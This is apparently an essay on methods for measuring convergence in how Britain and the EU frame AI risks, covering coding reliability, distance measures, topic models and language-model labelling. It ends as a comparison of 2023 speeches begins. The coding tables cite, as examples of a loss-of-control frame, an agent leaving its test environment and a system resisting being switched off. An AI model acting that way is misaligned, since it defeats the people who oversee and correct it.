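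| Include | An agent leaves its test environment; a system resists being switched off |
| Exclude | A criminal uses AI to attack a company (misuse); a chatbot gives a wrong answer (unreliability) |
| Clear example | The British minister's warning about agents that "behave unexpectedly or act beyond their instructions" |
| Borderline example | Virkkunen's remark that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control" |

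Virkkunen's remark is borderline because she demands control without describing a danger. Migineishvili, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, faced similar passages in reports on AI by committees in 18 American states. They counted a passage only if it explicitly mentioned a risk, challenge or concern, so they included a statement that there was a risk of personal data leaking but not "Data privacy is important".

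Under that rule, the British sentence would count but the EU sentence would not. A looser rule would include both. Either rule is defensible, but the coders must apply the same one to both sides. Recording a demand for human control separately, as a remedy, would also help.

### Codes from the texts or from a ready-made list

Faveri and Bhasin read all the strategies, noted recurring patterns, and sorted these into broad and specific codes. This keeps the codes close to what governments write about, but it is poorly suited to finding omissions, because a subject that no strategy mentions never gets a code. Their codebook has no specific code for loss of control. The nearest codes are general ones such as "Ensure Safety and Security", so governments could converge on loss of control without any change in the results.

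A ready-made list avoids this. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) sorts risks from earlier classifications into seven domains and 24 subdomains, each with a short definition that can serve as a code. By March 2026 the database had 1,725 risks from 74 documents. Migineishvili and colleagues applied an earlier version to the state reports. None of the 18 reports mentioned AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals, although 48 percent of the repository's sources did. A codebook drawn only from the state reports would probably have had no category for this risk, and nobody would have noticed the omission.

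The repository also has several weaknesses as a codebook for British and EU documents. Its domains overlap, and loss of control is not a single subdomain. A coder could classify an agent that breaks into another company's platform as AI pursuing its own goals, as dangerous capabilities, or as both. Coding such cases differently in British and EU texts would create a false gap between them. The repository has no subdomain for dependence on foreign technology, which a European government might well consider a risk. The closest ones cover the concentration of power and competition between developers.

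A second classification in the repository records whether people or AI systems cause a risk, whether they do so intentionally, and whether the risk occurs before or after deployment. This covers some of the causal part of a frame, but the repository has no codes for moral judgements or remedies. Slattery and colleagues say they have not tested whether outside coders can use their categories reliably. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes how researchers used a language model to apply the categories to more than 950 governance documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* now covers more than 1,000, most of them American.

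For Britain and the EU, the best approach is probably to start with the repository's list, read a sample of documents from both sides, and add codes for whatever is missing. Reading only British documents at this stage would produce a list of British concerns, on which the EU would score lower. *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Deductive Qualitative Coding* (2025) reports that the Comparative Agendas Project, which classifies policy topics across countries, dealt with a similar problem by reconciling codebooks that national teams had written separately.

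### Training coders and testing agreement

Coders usually practise on the same texts, compare their decisions and revise the codebook. Migineishvili and colleagues drew seven of their 18 reports at random. Three researchers read one of the seven as a common reference point, and pairs of researchers read the other six. The team then agreed on shared definitions. After training, coders should work independently on passages they have not discussed, because agreement on the practice texts may only reflect their memory of the discussion.

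The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of passages on which two coders made the same decision. It can be very misleading for rare frames. Suppose two coders read 100 passages and look for loss of control:

| | Coder 2 marks the frame | Coder 2 does not |
|---|---|---|
| Coder 1 marks the frame | 5 | 5 |
| Coder 1 does not | 5 | 85 |

The two coders agreed on 90 of the 100 passages, but in 85 of those neither marked the frame. At least one coder marked it in the other 15 passages, and both did in only 5.

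Krippendorff's alpha corrects for agreement that would arise by chance. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) gives the general formula:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Here the coders disagreed on 10 of 100 passages, so Dₒ is 0.10. Together they made 200 decisions, of which 20 were "present" and 180 were "absent". Dₑ is the probability that two decisions drawn at random from those 200 would differ:

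Dₑ = (2 × 20 × 180) / (200 × 199) ≈ 0.181

α = 1 − 0.10 / 0.181 ≈ 0.45

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Deductive Qualitative Coding* adopts Krippendorff's usual thresholds, under which values above 0.800 are reliable, values from 0.667 to 0.800 allow tentative conclusions, and lower values are insufficient. The coders in the example agree on 90 percent of passages, but their alpha is far below 0.667. If they had made the same number of "present" decisions but disagreed on only four passages, alpha would be 0.78, just below the threshold for reliability.

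The result depends heavily on how common the frame is. If each coder had marked it in half the passages and they had still disagreed on ten, expected disagreement would be about 0.50 and alpha would be 0.80.

Researchers should report alpha for each code, as *TACT* (2026), a procedure for coding with several AI models, recommends, because a good average can hide a poor result for a rare frame. The loss-of-control frame is likely to be rare in many documents. *From Vision to Validation* (2025) reports a single value above 0.79 for its coding of Gulf AI strategies, using Cohen's kappa, a similar measure for two coders. That value is respectable, but it does not show which codes caused difficulty.

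Low agreement directly affects measures of convergence. In the example, each coder separately finds the frame in 10 percent of passages, so their totals match even though they often chose different passages. The final score is 5 percent if the researchers count only passages that both coders marked, and 15 percent if they count passages that either marked. This 10-point difference is as large as many of the gaps researchers might hope to measure between Britain and the EU.

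Coders can also agree with each other and still be wrong, as *TACT* warns. Two people trained to treat every mention of "oversight" as loss of control would have a high alpha but a badly inflated loss-of-control score. Someone who knows the documents well should therefore check a sample of the coded passages.

### From codes to a score

People get stricter or more alert with practice, so coding all the 2023 documents first and the 2026 documents last could produce a trend that comes from the coders rather than the documents. Having one person code Britain and another the EU is worse, since any difference in strictness would be counted as part of the gap between the two. It is better to mix the documents at random and give both coders some from each side. Hiding names and dates may help, though a coder will probably still recognise the AI Act.

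Researchers then have to decide how to combine documents of different lengths. Suppose a government publishes a strategy with 100 passages, 10 of them on loss of control, and a speech with 10 passages, 5 of them on loss of control. Pooling the passages gives 15 out of 110, or about 14 percent. Averaging the two documents' percentages gives 30 percent. Pooling gives the longest document the most weight, while averaging gives a short speech as much weight as a national strategy. Reporting strategies and speeches separately avoids the choice.

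### What 74 national strategies show

Faveri and Bhasin used hand coding on a much larger scale. They searched for AI strategies from 205 states and territories and found that 95 had one. After excluding documents that were inaccessible or not in English, they coded 74 national strategies, published from 2017 to 2025, and the regional strategies of the EU, the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic countries. Their codes covered goals (what a strategy aims to achieve), approaches (how it plans to achieve them) and principles (the values it should respect). They scored each code 1 if it was present in a strategy and 0 if it was absent.

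The last column of the table below is calculated from their counts. A yes-or-no code present in a proportion p of strategies has variance p(1 − p).

| Code | Type | Strategies, out of 74 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support national AI research | Approach | 71 | 0.04 |
| Ethical AI use | Principle | 68 | 0.07 |
| Build capacity | Goal | 61 | 0.14 |
| Become an AI leader | Goal | 59 | 0.16 |
| Mentions innovation | Goal | 49 | 0.22 |
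| Human rights | Goal | 23 | 0.21 |
| National security | Goal | 15 | 0.16 |

They concluded that national strategies were converging strongly on economic competitiveness, research and ethical use, but still differed on human rights, public participation and values such as human dignity. Public consultation and a focus on legislation each appeared in fewer than 30 strategies.

The counts show that support for research and a commitment to ethical AI are close to universal in the strategies Faveri and Bhasin coded. They define convergence as the tendency of policies "to be or become more alike", which includes similarity at a single moment. But a total for 2017 to 2025 cannot show whether strategies became more alike during those years. Support for research had little room to grow, since only three of the 74 strategies lacked it and at least 15 of the 18 published in 2019 must therefore have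 had it.

Using variance also changes which codes governments appear to disagree on. The goal of becoming an AI leader was present in 59 strategies and absent from 15, while national security was present in 15 and absent from 59. The two codes therefore have the same variance, yet the paper treats the first as convergence and the second as divergence. Human rights has a slightly lower variance than innovation, which the paper presents as an area of convergence.

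To study change over time, Faveri and Bhasin added up the codes for each year and took a rising frequency as a possible sign of convergence. But governments can become less alike as a code becomes more common. If the share of strategies with a yes-or-no code rises from 10 to 50 percent, the variance rises from 0.09 to its maximum of 0.25. Sigma-convergence is a fall in spread, which starts only once more than half of the strategies have the code.

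The paper's approach can reasonably be defended if two governments count as alike only when both mention a subject, and not when both leave it out. The choice of whether to count shared absence also reversed Holzinger's results for environmental policy. If shared absence counts, about 82 percent of pairs agree when a subject's frequency is 10 percent, but only half do when it is 50 percent. If only shared presence counts, the proportion of similar pairs rises from 1 percent to 25 percent, so a rising frequency is evidence of convergence. However, the paper does not state this rule, and under it a shared omission of national security could never count as similarity.

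The yearly totals also depend on the number of strategies, which went from 3 in 2017 to 18 in 2019 and then down to 5 in 2022. The total for a code present in every strategy would have risen and fallen with that number, even if no government had changed its position. Faveri and Bhasin acknowledge this but decided against percentages, correctly noting that these would be unstable with so few strategies. The raw totals, however, are no more informative.

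The countries also differ from year to year. Canada, China and Finland published the first three strategies in 2017, while Jamaica, Nigeria and Zambia were among those that published in 2024. A change between those years may only reflect which countries were publishing. Faveri and Bhasin counted updated strategies separately, so in principle a better test would compare the first and latest strategies of each country that has published at least two. The sample would be small, but any change would be by the same governments.

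Excluding documents in other languages makes the set even less representative. The paper reports excluding 11 non-English strategies, but its appendix marks 20 countries' strategies as non-English. Seven of those countries are EU members, and the strategies of two other members, Croatia and Latvia, were inaccessible. The paper's comparison of EU governments with the Commission may therefore omit as many as nine of the 27 member states. That comparison found strong agreement on economic goals and regulation but less on diversity and inclusion.

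Scoring a topic as 1 if present and 0 if absent also ignores how much attention a strategy gives it. A single sentence on ethics counts as much as a chapter, and longer strategies are more likely to contain any given code. Migineishvili and colleagues kept more information when they compared how state reports treated benefits and risks in areas such as health and education. They gave 0 for absence, 1 for a passing mention and 2 for substantive discussion. The count for human rights covers only strategies that made human rights a *goal*, since a separate code records them as a principle, so the other 51 may still mention them.

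Faveri and Bhasin report no measure of intercoder reliability. They copied the supporting text for every code into a spreadsheet, which would let another researcher check each code marked present, but not find passages the coders missed. Without a reliability test, readers cannot tell how much of the difference between, say, 23 and 30 strategies is due to the coders. The near-universal codes are safer, because it would take many mistakes to turn 71 out of 74 into a minority.

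### Grading overlap instead of counting

Siddiqui and colleagues used grades rather than counts to compare the United States and China. They collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and extracted 430 quotations about risks and ways of governing AI. Researchers fluent in Chinese and English read the documents in the original. They then graded the overlap on each subject as strong if most or all of the material showed agreement, moderate if there was some agreement but also key differences, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

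Overlap on risks was strong for limited transparency for users and poor reliability. It was moderate for robustness, bias, interpretability, dangerous capabilities and cybersecurity, and weak for privacy. Agreement on remedies was weaker, with strong overlap only on bringing different groups together to discuss AI and on using AI to improve safety.

The advantage of grading is that it takes account of what the passages mean. American documents, for example, discussed how much an AI system would add to someone's ability to build a chemical weapon. A Chinese state-linked research institute tested models for hazardous chemicals as a kind of forbidden content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. A yes-or-no code would record both countries as concerned about chemical dangers and miss the difference. Siddiqui and colleagues instead gave dangerous capabilities a grade of moderate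 and explained why.

That single grade covers a lot of variation, though. Within dangerous capabilities, they found quite strong overlap on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but much less on AI's power to persuade people or evade human control. Someone interested only in loss of control would learn little from the word "moderate". The distance between grades also isn't fixed, so it makes no sense to average or subtract them. If the overlap between two governments rose from barely moderate to almost strong between 2023 and 2026, the grade would stay the same.

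The mix of genres is a problem here too. Thirteen of the 30 Chinese documents came from companies, compared with 3 of the 14 American ones. Of the 189 American quotations, 161 came from the executive branch, and President Biden's 2023 order on AI featured heavily. Some of the apparent differences between the countries may therefore be differences between company white papers and a presidential order. President Trump has since rescinded the order, so applying the same method to newer documents might give quite different grades.

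Siddiqui and colleagues say they did not use a formal measure of intercoder reliability. Two of them graded each case of overlap independently and settled disagreements by discussion. Discussion can correct mistakes, but readers cannot tell from the final grades how often the two initially disagreed, or whether one of them usually gave way. The team could have calculated alpha from the initial grades, using the version for ordered categories, which treats a disagreement between strong and weak as more serious than one between strong and moderate.

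## Measuring texts by computer

A team may need weeks to code a few dozen strategies by hand, and it has to start again if it changes the codebook. Software can process thousands of documents in an afternoon, but it introduces its own errors, some of which look like convergence.

Researchers mostly count words from a dictionary, fit topic models, compare embeddings, or have a large language model label the frames. Like hand coding, all four methods can score a government on several frames at once, so the measure applied to those scores has to cover more than one frame.

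### Comparing several frames at once

The gap d(t) covers a single frame. *Total variation distance* (TVD) combines the gaps on all of them:

TVD = ½ Σ |Bₖ − Eₖ|

Here Bₖ and Eₖ are the shares of emphasis that Britain and the EU give to frame k. Each side's shares add up to 1, so more emphasis on one frame means less on others. This makes every difference count twice, so the formula halves the sum. The result is the proportion of its emphasis that one side would have to move to match the other. It is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sides have no frame in common.

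*Cosine similarity* treats each side's shares as the coordinates of an arrow and measures the angle between the two arrows:

cos = Σ BₖEₖ / (√ΣBₖ² × √ΣEₖ²)

For shares of emphasis, it runs from 0 (no frame in common) to 1 (identical shares).

The following scores are invented:

| Frame | Britain, period one | EU, period one | Britain, period two | EU, period two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
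| Unsafe products | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Violation of rights | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

In period one the three gaps are 0.4, 0.4 and 0, so TVD is 0.4. In period two they are 0.1, 0.1 and 0, so TVD is 0.1. For cosine similarity, the period-one calculation is

(0.5 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3) / (√0.38 × √0.46) = 0.26 / 0.418 ≈ 0.62

and the same calculation for period two gives 0.33 / 0.34 ≈ 0.97. Distance has fallen and similarity has risen, so both measures show convergence.

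TVD and cosine similarity can also give different results. Cosine similarity multiplies the shares together, which gives large frames extra weight. If Britain's shares across three frames were (0.8, 0.2, 0) and the EU's were (0.8, 0, 0.2), TVD would be 0.2 and cosine similarity 0.94. If they then moved to (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), TVD would still be 0.2, but cosine similarity would fall to 0.89 because the two sides would no longer share one dominant frame. TVD is the better main measure for shares of emphasis because its value is easy to interpret.

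Both measures depend on how finely the researcher divides the frames. If loss of control and unsafe products were a single frame called "safety", Britain and the EU would each score 0.7 on it in both periods. TVD would be 0 throughout, and the table would no longer show convergence. A researcher can easily make this mistake because officials use the word "safety" for both kinds of risk.

### Counting words from a dictionary

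A dictionary here is a list of words and phrases for each frame. To calculate each frame's share of a text, a program counts how often its words and phrases occur, then divides by the total number of words or by the number of matches for all frames together. The main advantage is that anyone can repeat the count and see which words produced it.

Choosing the words is difficult because the same word can have different meanings. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) looked for the words typical of each of five subjects in 91 policies, most of them American. They used a standard score, TF-IDF, which is high for a word that appears often in one document but in few others, and compared each word's average score inside a subject with its average outside. The typical words for national security included "export", "control" and "country". Presumably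 many of the passages containing these words were about export controls. A dictionary that assigned "control" to the loss-of-control frame would therefore count trade restrictions as fear of losing control of AI.

Word counts also ignore negation. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (Kunjar, Smith and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two almost identically worded sentences about AI in education, one by people who are "supportive" of it and one by people who are "not supportive". Likewise, a minister who told Parliament there was no evidence of AI escaping human control would add to the count for loss of control.

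Quoted risks cause a similar problem, because a government summarising the replies to a public consultation repeats fears that it may not share. *Framing by Wording, Framing by Selection* (2026), an audit of French news headlines, looks for headlines that assign blame in the outlet's own voice, without attributing the claim to a source. A study of governments could adopt the same rule, but a dictionary can't apply it because it matches words regardless of whose view they express.

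Names can distort the counts as well. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, so each mention of it now adds one to the count for "security" rather than "safety". A researcher who forgot to remove the name would find what looked like a sudden British turn towards security, even if the documents had otherwise stayed the same.

### The company a word keeps

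One way to find out what officials mean by "safety" is to look at the words around it. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, did this for official texts from the EU, the United States and China, published from 2023 to 2025. They moved a window of 15 words through each text and recorded which words appeared in it together. They then calculated normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

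NPMI(x, y) = ln[p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))] / −ln p(x, y)

Here p(x) is the proportion of windows that contain word x, and p(x, y) is the proportion that contain both x and y. The score is 0 if the words appear together as often as chance would predict and 1 if they never appear apart.

| Closest to "safety" | EU | United States | China (*anquan*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | health (0.52) | robustness (0.38) | stability (0.24) |
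| Second | security (0.32) | reliability (0.34) | testing (0.23) |
| Third | trustworthy AI (0.27) | risk mitigation (0.23) | rights and interests (0.23) |

"Internal market" was also among the EU's top five. Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States treats it as a system to optimise, and China treats it as part of society's infrastructure, so the three are regulating different things even though they all talk about safety.

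The results are good evidence that texts can share vocabulary without sharing a framing, but weaker evidence for such a large conclusion. The AI Act often lists health, safety and fundamental rights together as things to protect, so the EU's highest score may largely come from one stock phrase. Guo and Zhang had also predicted that "fundamental rights" would be close to "safety" in the EU texts, yet it is not among the top five. The genres also differ, since a statute dominates EU policy while the American texts include a presidential order. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the Chinese column is not about quite the same word.

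They did not include Britain. Repeating the exercise with British and EU texts, with separate scores for 2023 and 2026, would show whether the two sets of texts shared more neighbours for "safety" in the later year. That would be better evidence of convergence than a rise in the use of the word.

### Topic models

A topic model does not need a dictionary. The researcher supplies a collection of documents, and the software looks for groups of words that tend to occur together. The classic version, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), assumes that every document is a mixture of topics and that every topic is a list of words with probabilities:

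p(w | d) = Σₖ θ_dk × φ_kw

The left-hand side is the probability of finding word w in document d. θ_dk is the share of topic k in the document, and φ_kw is the probability of the word within that topic. The software adjusts both to fit the observed words as closely as possible. For each document, it returns a set of topic shares, which can be used directly in the TVD formula. For each topic, it returns a list of words, which the researcher has to interpret in order to name the topic.

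LDA ignores word order, so it has the same problem with negation as a dictionary. It also finds subjects rather than frames. A topic whose main words are "agent", "control" and "test" would not show whether the government blames the developers, or whether it wants voluntary tests or a licence. Topics can also be very broad. An analysis published by the OECD reduced government documents from 38 countries to five topics, so a rare danger such as loss of control is unlikely to have its own topic.

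The researcher should fit one model to the British and EU documents together, because separate models would produce unrelated sets of topics. But a joint model may sort the texts by author, with one topic full of "Member States" and "providers" and another full of "regulators" and "Parliament". Britain and the EU would then look far apart because of their legal vocabulary.

Structural topic models use information about each document, such as its country and year, to estimate how a topic's share varies with them. They suit the study of convergence because they can test directly whether the difference in a topic's share between two governments has changed over time. *Strategically Constructed Narratives on Artificial Intelligence* combined such a model with close reading of the AI policies of 33 countries and found six common narratives, whose salience varied with time and country.

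Chirita and Chirita (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Europe*, used the same technique on the national strategies of EU member states. They report that emphasis on economic opportunity fell over time, emphasis on governance, compliance and risk rose, and emphasis on building capacity stayed fairly stable. The article does not give the number of documents, the number of topics or any of the shares, so the fall could have been from 40 to 38 percent or from 40 to 10 percent. The finding is therefore best treated as a hypothesis. It also concerns the member states, so it does not establish what the Commission did.

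BERTopic, a newer method, takes account of context. It splits the text into sentences or short passages, uses a language model to turn each into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, groups similar passages, and finds the words that distinguish each group. *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) applies it to eight EU documents from 2019 to 2025. In a preliminary test on three texts, including the AI Act, BERTopic's results were closer than LDA's to those of manual coding and were easier to interpret.

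The software produced 227 clusters, about 14 percent of which were too incoherent to interpret. Two experts independently assigned up to three themes to each remaining cluster, then agreed on a final list of 100. The documents from before the AI Act focused on ethical AI, data governance and risks to vulnerable groups, while the Act and later documents focused on enforcement and compliance. Risk and data protection remained prominent throughout, but attention to the environment and the future of work declined.

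Much of this shift may come from genre. The four earlier documents are recommendations and guidelines from an expert group that advised the Commission. The four later ones are the Act, two sets of official guidelines on applying it, and a code of practice for companies. The result reflects how EU texts changed as the EU moved from advice to law, which doesn't necessarily mean that its view of the dangers changed.

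The same team then applied the method to other international bodies in *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026). They examined 13 documents, eight from the EU and five from bodies such as the OECD, the UN and UNESCO. They found 100 topics in the EU documents and 58 in the others, with 26 in common, or about a fifth of the 132 different topics. That figure depends heavily on how experts named the topics, because the software processed each document separately. If the experts had called one cluster "oversight" and a similar one "human control", the overlap would be smaller. The team also warns of a "same terminology, different values" problem, in which institutions use the same words, such as "trustworthy", but hold different commitments.

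### Embeddings

BERTopic's first step turns each passage into an embedding, a list of often hundreds or thousands of numbers. Language models produce these lists so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. Researchers can also use embeddings without clustering, by calculating the cosine similarity between a British passage and an EU one, or between each passage and a written description of a frame. A warning about systems that "resist being switched off" can then match a description of loss of control even though it lacks the word "control".

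Carvão and colleagues used the second approach. They cut their 91 policies into 1,854 overlapping chunks of 200 words and compared each chunk with 31 descriptions of policy aims, such as testing requirements or export controls. A policy's score for an aim was the score of its best-matching chunk. The method identified the main subject of most policies correctly, with 73 of the 91 scoring highest on the subject the researchers had assigned them.

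It was much worse at separating related subjects. The 20 policies that Carvão and colleagues had chosen as models of "safety and security" scored 53.3 on average for that subject and 54.7 for national security. They regard the overlap as a real feature of AI policy, since cybersecurity laws serve both aims. That is reasonable, but the overlap would be a serious problem for a study of whether Britain frames AI as a security threat while the EU frames it as a safety problem.

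Most of the scores reported by Carvão and colleagues fell between 40 and 65 on a scale of 0 to 100, and they acknowledge that embeddings tend to compress the range. A similarity of 0.6 between two embeddings therefore cannot be compared with the 0.62 calculated from shares of emphasis in the invented example. Two texts about AI policy will have fairly similar embeddings whatever views they express. Carvão and colleagues also note that the scores measure whether a subject is present, not whether a provision promotes, restricts or exempts it. Negation and quoted risks remain problems.

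Scoring a document by its best-matching chunk also favours long documents. A long statute has hundreds of chunks and a short speech only a few, so the statute has many more chances of a high score on any frame. Averaging over all chunks avoids this, but a short, important passage in a long document then has little effect on the score.

In *How countries write their AI futures*, Antoine and Chalmers scored the latest AI strategies of 56 countries on eight themes (ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate) using x.Machina, a platform they co-founded. They say the scoring is based on text rather than keywords, so that two countries can be close while using different words, but they do not explain how it works. From the theme scores they calculated how each strategy balances ethics and regulation against growth and innovation, and how much it emphasises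 practical delivery. They also sorted the countries into four clusters.

Britain was in the same cluster as the United States, Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Sweden. France and Germany were in a different one, and the remaining two clusters also contained EU members, including Estonia and Finland. The national strategies therefore do not divide into a British model and an EU model. However, the study used only one document per country, so it cannot show change over time. None of its eight themes is a danger posed by AI, so two governments could have identical scores even if one worried about discrimination and the other about losing control of AI.

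### Labelling frames with language models

Large language models can follow a codebook. The researcher gives the model the definitions, the examples and a passage, and asks which frames the passage contains. The model returns labels and, if asked, a reason for each. The researcher adds up the labels as in hand coding. Unlike a dictionary, a model can be told to exclude denials and quotations, and to identify the problem, cause, moral judgement and remedy separately.

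Zhumadilov used language models to find the frames in 86 countries' strategies, published from 2017 to 2026 in many languages. The models extracted combinations of problem, cause, judgement and remedy from the texts, without starting from a ready-made list, and human readers checked the results. Each strategy received *frame salience scores*, which are the kind of shares used in the TVD formula. In the preliminary results, building national capacity was the most common emphasis, while frames about sovereignty and dependence on foreign technology were concentrated among lower-income countries and middle powers. The corpus consists of national strategies, so a comparison with the EU would require running the same procedure on Commission documents.

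The evidence on how accurately language models identify frames is mixed. Kunjar and colleagues tested several methods on American news coverage of the 2022 mpox epidemic. Two researchers developed a codebook of seven frames and labelled 100 articles, agreeing closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.84). Language models consistently did worse than the human coders, and in some tasks worse than smaller, older models trained on human labels. Language models have improved much since then, so the study's scores probably understate their accuracy in 2026, but a researcher still has to test the chosen model on the documents being studied.

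Accuracy can also vary between languages and between parts of a frame. *Institutional Floors and Partisan Lenses* (2026) compared labels from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with human labels for 100 French and 100 English social media posts about political violence. Kappa for frames was 0.45 in French and 0.39 in English. For moral evaluation, it was 0.07 in French and 0.15 in English, little better than chance. The French and English posts were about different killings, so language may not explain the difference in scores. The low scores for moral evaluation are a good reason to test each part of a frame separately.

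Even if the model is equally error-prone on both governments' texts, random confusion between categories makes the governments look more alike than they are. In the invented example, suppose the model labels one in five loss-of-control passages as passages about unsafe products, and the reverse. Britain's period-one scores become (0.44, 0.26, 0.3) and the EU's become (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), so TVD is 0.24 instead of 0.4. If the model made no such mistakes in 2023 documents but did make them in 2026 documents, perhaps because officials had begun to use new terms, the distance would appear to fall from 0.4 to 0.24 without any change in framing.

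A language model that finds frames where there are none can also make two governments look more alike than they are. MIT's *AI Governance Map* warns that its model sometimes marks a text as covering a subject merely because the text contains language about governance.

### Checking the results

The most important check is a comparison with human coders, and it has to cover each frame, each government and each period. Two figures are useful here. *Precision* is the proportion of the model's labels that the human coders confirm, and *recall* is the proportion of the human coders' labels that the model also found. Together they allow a correction:

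true share = labelled share × precision / recall

Suppose the model finds loss of control in 30 percent of both British and EU passages. In the British texts its precision is 0.8 and its recall 0.6, so the true share is 40 percent. In the EU texts its precision is 0.6 and its recall 0.9, so the true share is 20 percent. The measured shares are equal, but the true shares differ by 20 points. You couldn't detect this error from a single accuracy figure for the whole corpus.

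Researchers also need to compare the human coders with each other, since a model can hardly be expected to agree with people more than they agree among themselves. *Framing by Wording, Framing by Selection* did this with 499 headlines. Machine–human and human–human agreement differed by only 0.002 for rhetorical questions and 0.012 for blame, but by 0.177 for another category.

High human agreement does not guarantee that a model will do well, though. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 language models and used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion in about 31 percent of cases, and some set-ups for classifying ideology or frames did so in over 65 percent. The risk of a wrong conclusion was not linked to how well human coders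 had agreed on the task. It was greatest for results close to the threshold of statistical significance, so a finding that the gap between Britain and the EU had narrowed slightly would be especially unreliable.

Baumann and colleagues also showed how easily a researcher could get a desired answer. By choosing among the models and a handful of rephrased prompts, they could produce a statistically significant result for 94 percent of the hypotheses where no effect existed, and reverse the direction of 68 percent of the real effects. They recommend choosing the model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination tried. Using just 100 human labels, without any machine labels, kept false positives to around 10 percent, but such a small sample will miss many real effects.

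Changing the model alone can greatly change the results. Carvão and colleagues used the same prompt to have six commercial models score policies. Gemini 3 Pro scored the EU's Digital Markets Act, a law on competition among large online platforms, 100 for antitrust and 2.5 for industrial policy, while the team's own embedding method scored it 50 and 39. Neither set of scores is obviously wrong, but anyone who measured the 2023 documents with one method and the 2026 documents with the other would find a large change even if the framing had stayed the same. The safest course is to reprocess all the documents with one fixed version of one model, then repeat the analysis with other models to see whether the gap still narrows.

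A simpler test is to repeat the analysis with identical settings. Results can vary between runs because many topic models start from random values and language models can give different answers to the same prompt. If TVD falls in all of twenty runs, chance variation in the software is unlikely to explain the fall. Krippendorff's alpha can measure agreement between runs, as it does between human coders, but high agreement doesn't show that the results are correct, because a model can make the same mistake in every run.

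A language model may also have been trained on a famous document and on commentary about it. It might then label a passage of the AI Act according to that commentary instead of what the passage contains. To test for this, researchers can replace phrases such as "the Union" and "His Majesty's Government" with neutral ones and check whether the labels change.

The AI Act can be used to test how much a text's language affects its scores. The EU publishes the Act in all its official languages, and every version has the same legal force, so the French, German and English versions should get almost identical scores. If TVD between the English and French versions is 0.08, a difference of that size between a British text and a French strategy is not evidence that their framings differ. Machine translations into English need the same test, because a single word may cover both "safety" and "security",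 as the French *sécurité* often does, and the translator has to choose one.

Finally, researchers need to know how much two texts by the same government differ. Antoine and Chalmers point out that the American strategy in their study, the 2025 Action Plan, belongs in the growth-oriented cluster, while the shorter legislative recommendations of March 2026 would put the United States elsewhere on their map. The two documents have different purposes, so the United States can appear to move even if its government's views have not changed.

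Some difference would remain even if the purposes were the same, because short texts vary by chance. Two governments might both devote 40, 30 and 30 percent of their emphasis to three frames. If each published a text of 50 passages, drawn at random from that mixture with one frame per passage, the average TVD between the texts would be about 0.11. With 500 passages each, it would be about 0.04. In the invented example, the distance of 0.1 in period two is therefore no larger than expected between two short texts with the same framing, but the distance of 0.4 in period one is far larger.

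A practical baseline for Britain would be the average TVD between pairs of ministerial statements from the same few months, with a similar figure for the Commission. If British statements typically differed from one another by 0.15, a British–EU distance of 0.15 would mean that British and EU statements differed about as much as British statements do among themselves. A fall from 0.15 to 0.10 would then be too small to count as convergence.

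## What British and EU strategies and speeches show

Coding British and EU texts shows how much the choices described so far can matter. The coding below uses five frames and covers autumn 2023, 2025 and autumn 2026. It is a small illustration made for this comparison, and nobody has tested its reliability, so a difference of one grade could easily come from the coder's judgement rather than the texts.

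### Five frames and three grades

| Frame | The danger |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | AI systems act in ways their developers did not intend and may be unable to stop |
| Misuse and national security | Criminals, terrorists or hostile states use AI to attack people or countries |
| Harm to rights and consumers | AI products discriminate against people, deceive them or hurt them in other ways |
| Economic competitiveness | The economy misses out on growth from AI or falls behind its rivals |
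| Dependence on foreign technology | The country relies on others for chips, computing power or models |

A text gets a *strong* grade for a frame if it describes the danger and ties a policy to it, a *weak* grade if it mentions the danger in passing, and *none* if it does neither. Two sides have moved closer on a frame if their grades are fewer steps apart than before.

This comparison uses only the passages about AI. The EU texts for 2023 and 2026 include State of the Union addresses, the Commission President's annual speeches to the European Parliament. According to the Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), these speeches review the past year and set out priorities for the next one, so they also cover energy, defence and other subjects. The British texts are entirely about AI, so measuring AI's share of each whole speech would make the EU look uninterested in AI.

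### Autumn 2023

Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, spoke about AI at the Royal Society in London on 26 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley Park summit. Ursula von der Leyen had given her address on 13 September. Both quoted the same sentence from a statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, had published in May: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority".

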